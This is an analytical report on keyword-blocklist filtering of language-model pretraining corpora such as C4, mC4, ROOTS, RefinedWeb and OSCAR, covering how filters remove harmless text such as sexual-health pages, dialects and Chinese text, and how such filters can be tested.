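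C4's rule also resembles token filtering more than document filtering in its effect on the listed words. Rathi and Radford's document filter left medical words scattered through the pages it kept, which probably helps explain why it removed so much less knowledge than the token filter. C4 drops a page after one match, which leaves almost no listed words in the data. Related words such as "contraception" can still appear on other pages if they are not on the list, so a model could learn about the subject without learning its most common word.

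The audit of filters by Stranisci and colleagues supports the idea that a blocklist's vocabulary determines which topics lose text. Unlike the Shutterstock list, the Hatebase list flagged sentences about transgender people less often than sentences about cisgender people. The researchers attribute this to Hatebase's slurs not including words associated with transgender people.

Standard medical tests could easily miss a loss of this kind. If sexual health accounts for 3% of the questions on an exam, a model that drops from 60% to 30% on those questions loses less than one percentage point overall. Rathi and Radford's experiment can't show such a loss either, because it treated medicine as a single subject and counted pregnancy as non-medical.

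Other training data could make up for some of the loss. Many developers combine several sources, and a model trained on text about sexual health from a collection that wasn't filtered with the word list may learn most of what C4 lacks. The experiment with late filtering supports this, since exposure to medical text during part of the training preserved much of the models' medical knowledge. Larger models may also need fewer examples. Rathi and Radford warn that a very capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few documents that a filter misses. If so, it could also learn about contraception from the few pages that a word list doesn't remove.

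Further training on polite or helpful answers would probably not restore missing facts. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that filtering works well against precise knowledge, which a model gets from a small part of its training text, but poorly against general tendencies such as rudeness. A clinic's advice on treating an infection is precise knowledge. Letting the model look up the answer may work better, because the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* did well on questions about the missing biology when the prompt included a passage with the answer. A chatbot with a search tool could therefore answer many questions about sexual health, as long as the tool doesn't filter its results with a word list of its own.

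## What developers' own documents say about word lists

C4's builders named their word list and published their code. Most other developers have disclosed less, and what is known about their filters comes mainly from the technical reports they publish with their models. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 of these reports. The reports themselves show that word lists are more common than the survey suggests, and that developers use them in very different ways.

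### The survey of 55 reports

Stranisci and Hardmeier found most of the reports through six public leaderboards, which rank models by test scores. They searched each report for words such as "filter", "toxic" and "bias", and sorted the methods into eight classes.

| Class | Method | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Authoritative sources | Use only trusted collections such as Wikipedia | BERT, RoBERTa |
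| Document seeding | Choose web pages by a sign of approval, such as votes on Reddit | GPT-3, MPT-7B |
| Quality-based | Drop pages that differ too much from a reference collection | GPT-3, Gopher |
| Toxicity classifier | Drop text that a trained model scores as harmful | Qwen, Gemma, OLMo |
| Rule-based | Apply word lists or other fixed rules | T5, Falcon, Gemma |
| URL blacklist | Drop pages from listed sites | Falcon |
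| Human in the loop | Have people help choose or check the text | LaMDA, BLOOM, Phi-3.5 |
| Safety policy | Follow the developer's own policy | Gemini, Llama 3 |

For another ten models, including Anthropic's Claude, DeepSeek-V3, xAI's Grok-2 and Amazon's Nova, they found no description of a filter.

In their account, disclosure rose and then fell. The developers of early models such as BERT did not consider harmful text at all. A second group, which they say includes C4's developers, described their filters and released the results. Recent reports mostly describe filters too generally for anyone to reproduce them.

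All ten models without a description date from 2023 or 2024, which fits this account. However, two of them, Alpaca and Zephyr, were made by further training other developers' models, so their makers had no pretraining data to filter. The leaderboards may also make the decline look larger than it is. If commercial developers disclose less than academic ones and now build most of the top-ranked models, the average report becomes vaguer even if no developer discloses less than before.

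Stranisci and Hardmeier's survey undercounts word lists. Its rule-based class has three entries, C4, Falcon and Gemma, and only C4's filter is known to apply a word list to the text of pages. Falcon's builders searched only web addresses, and Google doesn't specify the heuristics it used for Gemma. But OpenAI, Meta and the BigScience collaboration describe word lists in their own reports on GPT-4, Llama 3 and BLOOM. Stranisci and Hardmeier put GPT-4 among the models with no described filter, and write that Meta detected toxic text for Llama 3 without removing it.

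### GPT-4, Llama 3 and undisclosed filters

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a filter meant to reduce erotic text in the pretraining data. OpenAI combined its own classifiers with "a lexicon-based approach" to find documents likely to contain such text. The report doesn't include the lexicon, the number of matches a document needed to be flagged, or the amount of text removed.

It also doesn't explain how the two methods were combined, which greatly affects how many harmless pages were removed. Suppose the lexicon matched 7% of harmless pages and the classifiers wrongly flagged 1%, independently of each other. OpenAI would have lost 0.07% of harmless pages if it removed only those flagged by both methods, and about 8% if it removed those flagged by either.

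This filter is one of the few publicly known steps in preparing GPT-4's data. *Dolma*'s item-by-item summary of what OpenAI disclosed has no entry for corpus size, quality filtering or the removal of duplicates.

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), which covers a later model, mentions safety classifiers and the company's Moderation API, which detects harmful content. The targets include hateful content, violence, child sexual abuse material and information about weapons of mass destruction. The card doesn't mention a word list. OpenAI may have stopped using one, or may just not have mentioned it.

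According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta first removed websites known to contain adult content and sites ranked as harmful under its safety standards. It then used "dirty word" counting to find adult websites that were not on its domain lists. Meta cites Raffel and colleagues for this method, although their rule for C4 requires only one match, not a count. The term "counting" suggests that Meta set a minimum number of matches, but the paper doesn't specify the number, the word list, or whether Meta counted words per page or per site.

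*A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (2025) calls filtering by undisclosed criteria "blackbox filtering" and finds that most proprietary companies filter with their own policies and tools. In an older example, Arnett and colleagues note that DeepMind filtered the data for its Gopher model with Google SafeSearch, which mainly targets pornography. Outsiders can't tell from such a description whether a word list was involved.

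### One-match lists in other languages

In 2020 a Google team extended C4 to 101 languages, creating a corpus called mC4 to train a model called mT5. Many languages don't use English punctuation, so the team replaced C4's punctuation test with a requirement that a page have at least three lines of 200 or more characters. But *mT5* (2020) reports that the team kept the rule of removing any page that contains a bad word.

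*A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) identifies mC4's word list as the Shutterstock list. That list covers only 28 languages, so at least 73 of mC4's languages had no list unless the mC4 team found or wrote others. Without a list, neither pornography nor harmless pages containing listed words would have been removed this way. Shutterstock invites readers to add words, so volunteers may have written much of the non-English lists.

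The clearest evidence of damage outside English comes from another Google team's paper, *UniMax* (Chung, Constant and colleagues, 2023). When the team revised mC4, it dropped from the blocklist every term that by itself removed more than 10% of a language's documents. All the dropped terms were in Chinese or Japanese, which are written without spaces between words. The filter had been finding these terms inside common, inoffensive words.

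Dropping the terms from the blocklist more than doubled the Chinese part of the corpus, so they had been removing more than half of the Chinese text otherwise kept. By comparison, the whole English list removed 7% of C4's pages. Chung and colleagues report that mC4 had about 70 times as much English text as Chinese. If the Chinese part had been twice as large, the ratio would have been about 35.

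The 10% test is easy to run and doesn't require anyone who reads the language, but it can only find terms that remove a large share of all pages in that language. A word that removes 90% of the pages about contraception but only 1% of all pages would pass.

Chung and colleagues also let a random 0.1% of pages with bad words through the filter so that models would have at least a little exposure to every term, which they expect to help with tasks such as detecting toxicity. In C4, the same change would restore about 28,600 of the 28.6 million removed pages. That might be enough for a model to learn what a common listed word means, but it would barely change the removal rate for any topic or dialect.

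Some developers have written lists for a single language. *Fietje* (2024) describes a Dutch model whose training data excluded every document containing a word from a list based partly on Wikipedia's article about Dutch profanity. The paper acknowledges that the list includes ambiguous words such as "zak", which is an insult but also means "bag" or "pocket". The list also contains "pleuritis", the Dutch medical term for inflammation of the lining of the lungs.

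Dutch speakers often swear with the names of diseases, and the list also includes insults based on cancer, typhus and tuberculosis. A Dutch profanity list can therefore remove medical pages that have nothing to do with sex, which is much less likely with the English list. *Fietje* justifies the strict rule on the grounds that the model was already pretrained and was only receiving more pretraining. That makes losing general knowledge less of a concern, but the model still needs Dutch text to learn Dutch medical terms. A planned later version would combine the word list with a classifier or a perplexity measure.

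*Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) describes blocking whole websites based on the words on their pages. The developers blocked a site if the share of its pages with a banned expression was above 0.005, presumably meaning 0.5%. On a site with fewer than 200 pages, a single matching page is enough to remove the whole site, including up to 198 other pages that contain no banned expression. The developers chose their thresholds to catch as much harmful text as possible, and they acknowledge that the blocklist includes many harmless sites.

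### BLOOM's narrower lists

BigScience, a collaboration of more than a thousand researchers, tried to avoid these problems when it built the ROOTS corpus for its model BLOOM. *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* gives the instructions that native speakers followed when they edited the word lists:

- Keep only words that are associated with pornography and always used in a sexual context.
- Remove words with medical, scientific, colloquial or everyday uses.
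- Remove all insults.
- Remove all words that refer to race or sexual orientation.

BigScience wanted its word lists only to reduce pornographic spam. Under its instructions, neither "sex" nor "pleuritis" could be on a list. The disadvantage is that the lists are not designed to catch hate speech, because they exclude insults and slurs.

The program also divided Chinese text into words before looking for matches, which should prevent most of the errors that Chung and colleagues found in mC4. In Vietnamese, spaces can separate the parts of a single word, so the program also checked pairs and triples of neighboring parts.

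BigScience applied the lists only to text from OSCAR, which supplied 38% of ROOTS. It used OSCAR only for the 13 languages in which native speakers had set the filter cutoffs. For other languages, such as Yoruba and Swahili, it relied on sources that its members had selected. The mC4 team, by contrast, seems to have included crawled text in dozens of languages for which it had no word list. BigScience's approach depends on volunteers, and it yields much less text in languages without them.

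### Word lists applied to web addresses

*The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* describes word lists that never touch the text of a page. Besides banning known domains, its builders searched each web address for words from three lists:

- Words on the "strict" list, such as "groupsex", count anywhere in the address, even if punctuation breaks them up.
- Words on the "hard" list, such as "porn" and "orgy", count only as whole words.
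- Words on the "soft" list, such as "sex", "webcam" and "escort", count only if the address contains at least two of them.

A single word from the soft list has no effect on its own, which protects medical and legal pages. The builders also left "ass" off the strict list because it occurs in "massachusetts".

*FLUX*, the 2026 pipeline with similar lists, swaps the matching rules for "strict" and "hard" words. This could cause errors if a developer copies the words from one project and the matching rules from the other. For example, "orgy" is fairly safe to match as a whole word, but matching it as a string also catches an address containing "porgy-and-bess".

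Filters that check web addresses remove very little text. In a test on part of a 2025 Common Crawl snapshot, the domain blocklist in *FLUX* removed 0.26% of the text, and its three word lists removed another 0.08%. C4's word list removed 21% of the tokens that had survived the other cleaning rules. That is about sixty times the combined share in *FLUX*, though the comparison is rough because the starting text was different.

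Some of that gap is harmful text that a URL filter can't detect. Of the roughly 4.6 million domains on RefinedWeb's blocklist, about 4.5 million are in the "adult" category and only 390 are in the hate and racism category. Arnett and colleagues write that URL lists in general may reduce pornography but don't directly address other toxic text.

An address list can cover many languages at once. *FineWeb2* (2025) blocked adult sites before separating the crawl by language, so the same list applied to every language. The list may still cover some languages better than others. The Japanese corpus started with UT1, the public blocklist that RefinedWeb and *FLUX* also use. Its developers found that UT1 had too few Japanese sites, so they added their own rule about banned expressions.

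Developers can also use a list to label pages without deleting them. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) describes a later version of OSCAR that marks pages from listed addresses as "adult" and lets users of the corpus decide whether to remove them. In French, 32,870 of about 52 million documents have the label, including 1,063 from the website of *Têtu*, a magazine for gay readers. The researchers read the first 100 labeled documents and judged 77 to be pornographic. They suspect that some of the other 23 came from harmless sites whose addresses used to belong to adult sites.

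Filtering by web address therefore doesn't guarantee fair treatment of gay people's writing. One wrong entry on the address list can remove a magazine's entire archive, whereas C4's rule would remove only the articles containing a listed word. But a wrong entry is much easier to find and correct than millions of separate deletions, and OSCAR still contains the affected articles.

### The designs compared

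The table summarizes the rules as their developers describe them.

| Corpus or model | Where the words or sites are looked up | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| C4, mC4 | Text of the page | One match removes the page |
| Revised mC4 | Text of the page | One match removes the page, with a 0.1% chance of keeping it |
| Fietje | Text of the document | One match removes the document |
| ROOTS | Text of the page | A high ratio of listed words removes the page |
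| GPT-4 | Text of the document | Lexicon and classifiers, combined in an undisclosed way |
| Llama 3 | Not stated | Word count, after removal of known adult domains |
| Japanese web corpus | All pages of a site | A match on more than 0.5% of pages removes the site |
| RefinedWeb | Web address | One strong word or two weaker ones remove the page |
| OSCAR (2022) | Web address | A listed site gives the page a label |

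The order of the filters affects how strict a word list should be. Suppose 2% of pages are pornographic, and a listed word appears on 90% of those and on 5% of the others. By the precision formula given earlier, 27% of the pages that a one-match rule removes are pornographic. If a domain list has already removed three quarters of the pornography, that figure falls to 8%, because the word list still matches just as many harmless pages. A developer who blocks domains first, as Meta did, therefore has more reason to require several matches before removing a page.

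The open recipes from 2025 and 2026 mostly avoid C4's design. *FineWeb2* and *FLUX* filter pages by web address, and the German phone model in *From Data to Device* uses a ratio. These few projects are not evidence of what the largest commercial developers do.

### C4 inside later corpora

Developers can train on C4's filtered text without choosing a word list themselves, because later corpora contain C4. RedPajama includes it as one of several sources, and Deas and colleagues name OpenLLaMA as a model trained on RedPajama. Another team removed duplicates from RedPajama to make SlimPajama, which the chipmaker AMD used to train a small model, AMD-Llama-135M. The word list that nine engineers chose for C4 in 2019 therefore affected AMD's model too.

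The effect is weaker in such mixtures than in C4. RedPajama and SlimPajama also contain Common Crawl text from outside C4, which may include pages on the same subjects as the ones C4's list removed. How much this text makes up for the loss depends on how it was filtered.

Models trained on a single language from mC4 have less other data to make up for pages the word list removed. *IT5* (2022) describes models trained on the Italian part of mC4, and *Cabrita* (2023) describes a model trained on the Portuguese part. Both teams cleaned the text further, and the Cabrita team's extra rules, on features such as length and symbols, removed about 22% of the pages in a sample. This cleaning couldn't restore pages that Google had already removed with its word list. No version of mC4 without the word list seems to be public, so nobody can repeat for Italian or Portuguese the comparison that Dodge and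 colleagues made for English.

Some later corpora copied C4's filtering rules instead of its text. Penedo and colleagues did this for FineWeb but left out the Shutterstock word list. *GneissWeb* (2025), which starts from FineWeb's text, describes FineWeb as using all of C4's "heuristic quality filters" except the punctuation test. A reader who knows that C4 used this word list could easily misread the description to mean that FineWeb, and every corpus made from it, had been filtered with the list.

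## How filters are tested before use

Developers usually test a filter with an ablation, training identical models on filtered and unfiltered text and comparing their scores. They can also check the filter against labeled documents, count how much of each group's text it removes, or read some of the removed pages. FineWeb's published tests don't cover C4's word list, though its builders adopted most of C4's other rules after testing them.

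### Benchmark scores

Raffel and colleagues did not test C4's word list separately from the other cleaning rules. The models they compared had about 220 million parameters and trained on 34 billion tokens.

Penedo and colleagues tested C4's rules in more detail. They trained models with 1.71 billion parameters on about 28 billion tokens each. For every version of the data, they trained two models on different random samples and averaged their scores on eight benchmarks covering common sense, science and general knowledge. They picked benchmarks on which a small model's scores varied little between runs, rose steadily during training and were better than chance.

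They applied C4's rules to the April 2019 crawl, which C4 itself came from. The table shows the effects on HellaSwag scores. In this test, the model picks the most sensible continuation of a description of an everyday situation.

| C4 rule | Tokens removed | Effect on HellaSwag score |
|---|---|---|
| Lines must end in punctuation | About 30% | Largest gain from a single rule |
| Length | 4.3% | Small gain |
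| No curly brackets | 2.8% | Small gain |
| "Lorem ipsum", JavaScript and cookie notices | Under 0.5% each | Not tested separately |
| All of these except punctuation | About 7% | Larger gain than from punctuation alone |

The word list would have been a natural candidate for a separate test, because in C4 it removed 21% of the tokens left by the other rules, far more than the curly-bracket rule removes here. Penedo and colleagues mention the list when they describe C4, and one of them, Colin Raffel, is the first author of the paper that introduced C4.

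A model trained on data filtered with all the rules in the table matched the HellaSwag score of a model trained on C4 itself. This suggests that the word list made little difference to that score. The evidence is weak, though, because Penedo and colleagues also used different methods from C4's to extract text from the pages and remove duplicates.

*Dolma* reports similar tests with 1.2-billion-parameter models trained on up to 150 billion tokens. C4's punctuation rule alone gave better results than C4's full set of rules. Some of the other rules may therefore be unhelpful, but this comparison doesn't show whether the word list is one of them.

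### What average scores miss

A filter can raise benchmark scores and still make a model worse at a variety of English that the benchmarks leave out. For example, models trained on FineWeb-Edu, the educational part of FineWeb, scored higher than models trained on FineWeb on both MMLU (37% versus 33%) and ARC, a set of science questions (57% versus 46%). But when Penedo and colleagues measured perplexity on many kinds of text, some of the results were much worse.

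| Text | Perplexity, FineWeb | Perplexity, FineWeb-Edu |
|---|---|---|
| Academic papers | 12.2 | 10.2 |
| Wikipedia articles on public health | 12.8 | 11.8 |
| Reddit posts | 23.8 | 29.9 |
| White-aligned tweets | 98.5 | 192.4 |
| African American English (AAE) tweets | 246.9 | 575.1 |

Perplexity roughly doubled on White-aligned tweets and rose 2.3-fold on tweets in African American English (AAE). Most of the increase was therefore common to tweets in general, and a smaller part was specific to AAE. FineWeb-Edu's filter, which selects text suitable for schools, is very different from a word list, but any filter could have the same effect.

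Averaging perplexity over a whole corpus would have hidden the loss. The average loss is

L = Σ wᵢLᵢ

where wᵢ is the share of the text that belongs to variety i and Lᵢ is the model's loss on it. A 2.3-fold rise in perplexity is a rise of 0.85 in loss. If AAE makes up 0.1% of the text, the average loss rises by only 0.00085, which raises overall perplexity by less than a tenth of a percent.

Multiple-choice benchmarks have the same problem. If 0.1% of the questions were in AAE, a model could lose at most 0.1 percentage points by getting them wrong, and if none were, its score might not change at all. The 16 extra filters that Penedo and colleagues tried for FineWeb had average scores between 42.03% and 42.93%, so a change of 0.1 points would be hard to notice.

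Benchmark averages can stay almost the same even after very large deletions. One of those 16 filters removed 57% of the tokens and another removed 4%, and both scored 42.58%. Raffel and colleagues cut their training text to its first 1/64 and repeated it 64 times. The score on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, fell from 83.28 to 82.87, and the SuperGLUE score rose from 71.36 to 72.03. If losing 98% of the text barely changes a test score, losing a few hundred thousand pages in one dialect is unlikely to change it noticeably. Raffel and colleagues point out that larger models may be more sensitive.

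The keyword list in *Alignment Pretraining* is more like C4's. It flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data, including many unrelated documents. The researchers replaced the flagged documents with others from the same corpus, and the resulting models did about as well on general benchmarks as those trained on unfiltered data. This is good evidence that the list did no broad damage, but the models may still know less about some subjects covered in the removed documents.

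Separate scores for each kind of text can reveal such losses. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) reports that a filter based on perplexity raised a model's overall score but greatly lowered its score on symbolic problems. The training data was mostly English web text with a little program code, much of which the filter had removed.

Some evaluations separate varieties of English. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) measures how well models predict text from the International Corpus of English, which has about a million words from each of 12 countries or regions. About 60% of each part is speech, including conversations and lessons. A developer could compare losses on each part for models trained with and without the filter, although a national sample doesn't isolate a dialect such as African American English.

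Small test models limit which questions can be used to compare filters. *RedPajama* (2024) compared filters using 468-million-parameter models and warns that many tasks are too hard for models of this size to reveal differences between datasets. Models trained on C4, FineWeb and two filtered versions of RedPajama-v2 all had average scores between 35.8 and 36.5. An exam on sexual health might therefore show no difference only because every small model is guessing. Loss on sexual health pages kept out of training would be a better measure, since even a small model predicts some pages better than others.

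### Labeled test sets

To test a filter on a labeled test set, developers run it on documents they have already marked as harmful or harmless and count its mistakes. This takes much less compute than an ablation, which requires training a language model for each filter.

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) compared several ways of finding text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers had no labeled documents, so they used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write some. The model answered chemistry and biology questions from MMLU to produce the harmless documents, and a version trained only to be helpful answered questions from WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, to produce the harmful ones.

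| Method | F1 score | Cost of use |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions | 0.96 | Too expensive for the full corpus |
| Small language model trained on labeled examples | 0.94 | Affordable for the full corpus |
| fastText, a simple classifier based on words and word pairs | Below 0.94 | Orders of magnitude cheaper than the small model |
| String matching with a list of names | Not measured | Cheapest |

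The string-matching method scored each document by the density of listed names in it, so a single match in a long document counted for little. Chen and colleagues gave it no F1 score because they designed it to catch only some of the harmful text. The test therefore doesn't show how a word list compares with a classifier.

Chen and colleagues then pretrained models on filtered text, and the ranking of the filters changed. Adding the list of names to the small classifier did not consistently improve the results. Adding Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a second step slightly increased the models' knowledge of weapons, despite its higher F1 score. The researchers suggest that real web pages differ too much from the synthetic documents in the test.

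The small classifier worked best by itself. At the chosen cutoff, filtering with it lowered the models' accuracy on the weapons questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed a third of the models' advantage over guessing. Scores for prose, code, general knowledge, and harmless chemistry and biology did not fall significantly, but mathematics scores varied more between cutoffs.

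Testing on harmless chemistry and biology made sense because a filter for weapons text is most likely to damage those subjects. The equivalent test for a list of mostly sexual words would cover contraception, sexually transmitted infections and sexual offenses law.

A high F1 score can also be misleading when harmful documents are much rarer on the web than in the test set. Suppose 2% of a developer's million documents are harmful. The filter catches 90% of those and wrongly removes 5% of the others.

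| | Removed | Kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted documents | 18,000 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Harmless documents | 49,000 | 931,000 | 980,000 |
| All documents | 67,000 | 933,000 | 1,000,000 |

The filter's precision is 18,000/67,000, or 27%. F1 is

2PR / (P + R)

where P is precision and R is recall. On these documents, F1 is 0.41. On a test set with equal numbers of targeted and harmless documents, the same filter would have a precision of 95% and an F1 of 0.92. A developer who knows the recall and the false-positive rate can work out the precision for any corpus, but F1 alone isn't enough to do so.

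### Removal rates by group

A filter with an overall false-positive rate of 5% can have a much higher rate for some kinds of text. The 49,000 harmless documents removed in the example might be divided as follows.

| Harmless documents | Total | Removed | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual health | 10,000 | 4,000 | 40% |
| A minority dialect | 1,000 | 400 | 40% |
| Everything else | 969,000 | 44,600 | 4.6% |
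| All | 980,000 | 49,000 | 5% |

If the filter removed no harmless documents in the first two rows, the overall rate would fall only from 5% to 4.6%. To find the 40% rates, testers need to know which group each document belongs to, and web pages are rarely labeled that way. Dodge and colleagues used a dialect classifier, which makes many mistakes on web pages.

*Dolma* used location as a proxy for dialect when testing its toxicity classifier for bias. The test compared how many comments the classifier marked as toxic in Reddit forums about particular countries, including only countries with more than 50,000 comments. At every toxicity cutoff, the difference between any two countries was less than 5%, and *Dolma* concluded that there was little or no bias.

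This check assumes that most people commenting in a country's forum live there and speak its variety of English, and that the forums contain similar shares of truly toxic comments. The paper states both assumptions, but the second is hard to defend without reading the comments, since moderators differ in strictness. If the 5% limit means percentage points, it is also loose. A classifier that marked 4% of one country's comments and 8% of another's would pass, even though one rate is double the other. The check also compares countries, so it could not detect bias against AAE, which is spoken within the United States.

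Texts of known origin are a more reliable guide to a variety of English than a forum's name. *Dolma* reports a test of its language detector on documents from nine countries in the International Corpus of English, and at the cutoff used, the detector accepted every document as English. Running C4's word list on the same documents would be easy and would give removal rates for Indian, Jamaican and other varieties without the need for a dialect classifier.

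In a much larger study, *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) found 10.3 million websites with an "about" page in 24 snapshots of Common Crawl. From these pages they extracted each site's topic, whether it belonged to a person or an organization, the person's occupation or other social role, and the country. They then ran ten filters on a random page from each site: six quality filters and four language detectors, including the one used for C4.

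None of the ten is a banned-word list. One rule from DeepMind's Gopher model is called a "wordlist", but it requires a page to contain common words such as "the" and "of". The table gives some removal rates for Gopher's full set of rules.

| Site or owner | Pages removed |
|---|---|
| Counselors | 16% |
| Psychotherapists | 17% |
| Law | 19% |
| Northern Europe | 26% |
| Eastern Asia | 31% |
| Jewelry designers | 42% |
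| Women's fashion | 47% |

Lucy and colleagues also compared the filters by having each remove roughly the lowest-scoring tenth of pages. One language detector, CLD2, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. Some of this gap comes from subject matter, because 29% of the Eastern Asian sites fall under a single topic, mostly equipment, that the detectors tend to score low.

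To separate these causes, the researchers fitted a regression, which estimates the effect of each characteristic while holding the others constant. The characteristics were topic, continent, page length and whether the site belonged to a person. Topic often had the strongest effect, but all four language detectors still gave Asian sites the lowest scores. Audits of C4's word list haven't made this adjustment, so they can't separate the effect of dialect or identity from the effect of topic and page length.

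Researchers could use the same dataset to test a word list. Gopher's rules remove few pages from counselors and psychotherapists, but a word list might remove many, because they often write about sex and relationships. The dataset is less useful for studying race or gender. Lucy and colleagues chose not to extract these because few website owners state them and guesses could be wrong.

### Reading samples of removed text

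Reading a sample of the removed text shows how much of it was harmful and can also explain an unexpected removal rate. Lucy and colleagues read 20 random pages from topics that filters often removed and found that many of the low-scoring pages were lists of product names and specifications from sites that probably relied on pictures. Twenty pages are enough to suggest this explanation but not to estimate how often it applies.

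Suppose a developer reads 50 of the 67,000 removed documents in the example and judges 14 of them, or 28%, to be of the targeted kind. The Wilson interval, a standard way to express the uncertainty in a proportion, is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the proportion in the sample, n is the sample size and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Here the interval runs from 17% to 42%. Reading 500 documents and finding the same proportion would narrow it to between 24% and 32%. Fifty documents are enough to show that most removals were mistakes, but not to choose between two filters with precisions of 25% and 35%.

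A random sample of removed documents is also a poor way to find harm to a small group. The 400 removed documents in the minority dialect make up 0.6% of all removals, so a sample of 50 would contain none of them about 74% of the time. A better test takes 50 harmless documents in that dialect and counts how many the filter removes. If it removes 20, the interval for the false-positive rate is 28% to 54%, far above the overall rate of 5%.

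Reading removed documents doesn't show what harmful text the filter missed. In the example, 2,000 of the 933,000 remaining documents, or about one in 470, are documents the filter was meant to remove. A reader who checked 50 of the remaining documents would find none of these about 90% of the time, and would have to read roughly 4,700 to find ten.

These calculations assume that the documents are independent. If 50 pages come from ten websites, five from each, and pages on the same site tend to be alike, they may provide no more information than about 17 independent pages. Stranisci and colleagues allowed for this by resampling whole documents instead of single sentences when they measured agreement between filters. Their Wilson intervals for the groups' flag rates don't include this correction and are probably too narrow.

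The results are also uncertain because readers can disagree, as the two students in that audit did. Chen and colleagues checked samples of the text their classifier flagged and report that it matched what they wanted to remove, but they don't say how many samples they checked or how many mistakes they found.

### Alternatives to deleting every match

A developer who finds that a one-match word list removes too much harmless text has several other options.

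| Alternative | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| A different threshold | *Dolma*: the stricter of two cutoffs gave higher benchmark scores | Little computation, but more harmful text kept or more harmless text lost |
| A classifier that considers context | Chen and colleagues: less knowledge of weapons, with no significant loss in most other tests | Labeled examples and time on specialized chips |
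| Labels instead of deletion | *RedPajama*: developers can compare many filters on the same text | Storage, and a decision for every user |
| Additional sources | *Dolma*: a small share of academic text was nearly as useful as a large one | Finding enough suitable text |

Changing a filter's threshold takes the least work. A word list could require several matches or a minimum ratio. Nobody seems to have trained models to compare such thresholds for C4's list, but *Dolma* reports a comparison for its toxicity classifier, which removes single sentences. A cutoff of 0.4 removed 5.5% to 7.3% of the text, and 0.0004 removed 29.1% to 34.9%. The stricter cutoff generally gave better benchmark scores, although Longpre and colleagues had found that stricter toxicity filtering lowered scores on question answering.

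*Dolma* still used the lenient cutoff to keep enough text for its target of two to three trillion tokens. Choosing the cutoff by benchmark scores alone would have deleted about a third of the text. Small changes to the cutoff would have had little effect. Most comments in the dialect check scored close to 0 or 1, so any cutoff between 0.1 and 0.9 gave similar results.

A classifier can distinguish a clinic's page from pornography even if both use the same words. Penedo and colleagues used 6,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips to score 15 trillion tokens with their classifier for educational text. At that rate, scoring the 198 billion tokens of C4.EN.NOBLOCKLIST would take about 80 chip-hours. A two-stage filter that scored only the 42 billion tokens removed by the word list would take about 17.

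Preparing and testing a classifier takes more computation than running it. Penedo and colleagues had a large language model score 460,000 pages to provide training examples, and the classifier had an F1 of 0.82 on pages not used in training. Their ablations for FineWeb took about 80,000 chip-hours in total. By comparison, *Dolma*'s software can apply C4's rules to a terabyte of text in 122 hours on ordinary processors. A classifier may also be biased against some dialects, so it needs the same group-by-group checks as a word list.

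Labeling leaves the text in place and records which filters would have removed it. RedPajama-v2 covers 84 snapshots of Common Crawl and comes with labels based on the rules of C4, Gopher, RefinedWeb and other projects. Users can try different combinations of filters without processing the crawl again, and auditors can examine the text that a particular rule would have removed. Labels alone don't make a model better or fairer, because a developer can still delete every page with a label.

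Some developers, including SafeLM's, also show such labels to the model during training. Chen and colleagues object that the model still learns the harmful material, so a determined user might extract it. This matters a great deal for material about weapons but much less for pages flagged by a word list, since many of those pages are harmless.

Adding sources can make up for deleted text if enough similar text exists elsewhere. *Dolma* compared models trained on mixtures with 4.9% and 24.2% academic papers. The two models predicted academic text almost equally well, and both did better than a model trained only on web pages. A modest collection of reliable pages on sexual health might therefore replace much of what a word list removes on that subject.

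For African American English (AAE), 5% of a corpus the size of C4.EN would be about 8 billion tokens. Deas and colleagues' classifier probably labeled only a few hundred million tokens as AAE in the version of C4 made without the word list. Interviews with AAE speakers are a more reliable source, but they are rare. A share much smaller than 5% might still help, though *Dolma*'s experiment with academic papers did not test a share that small.
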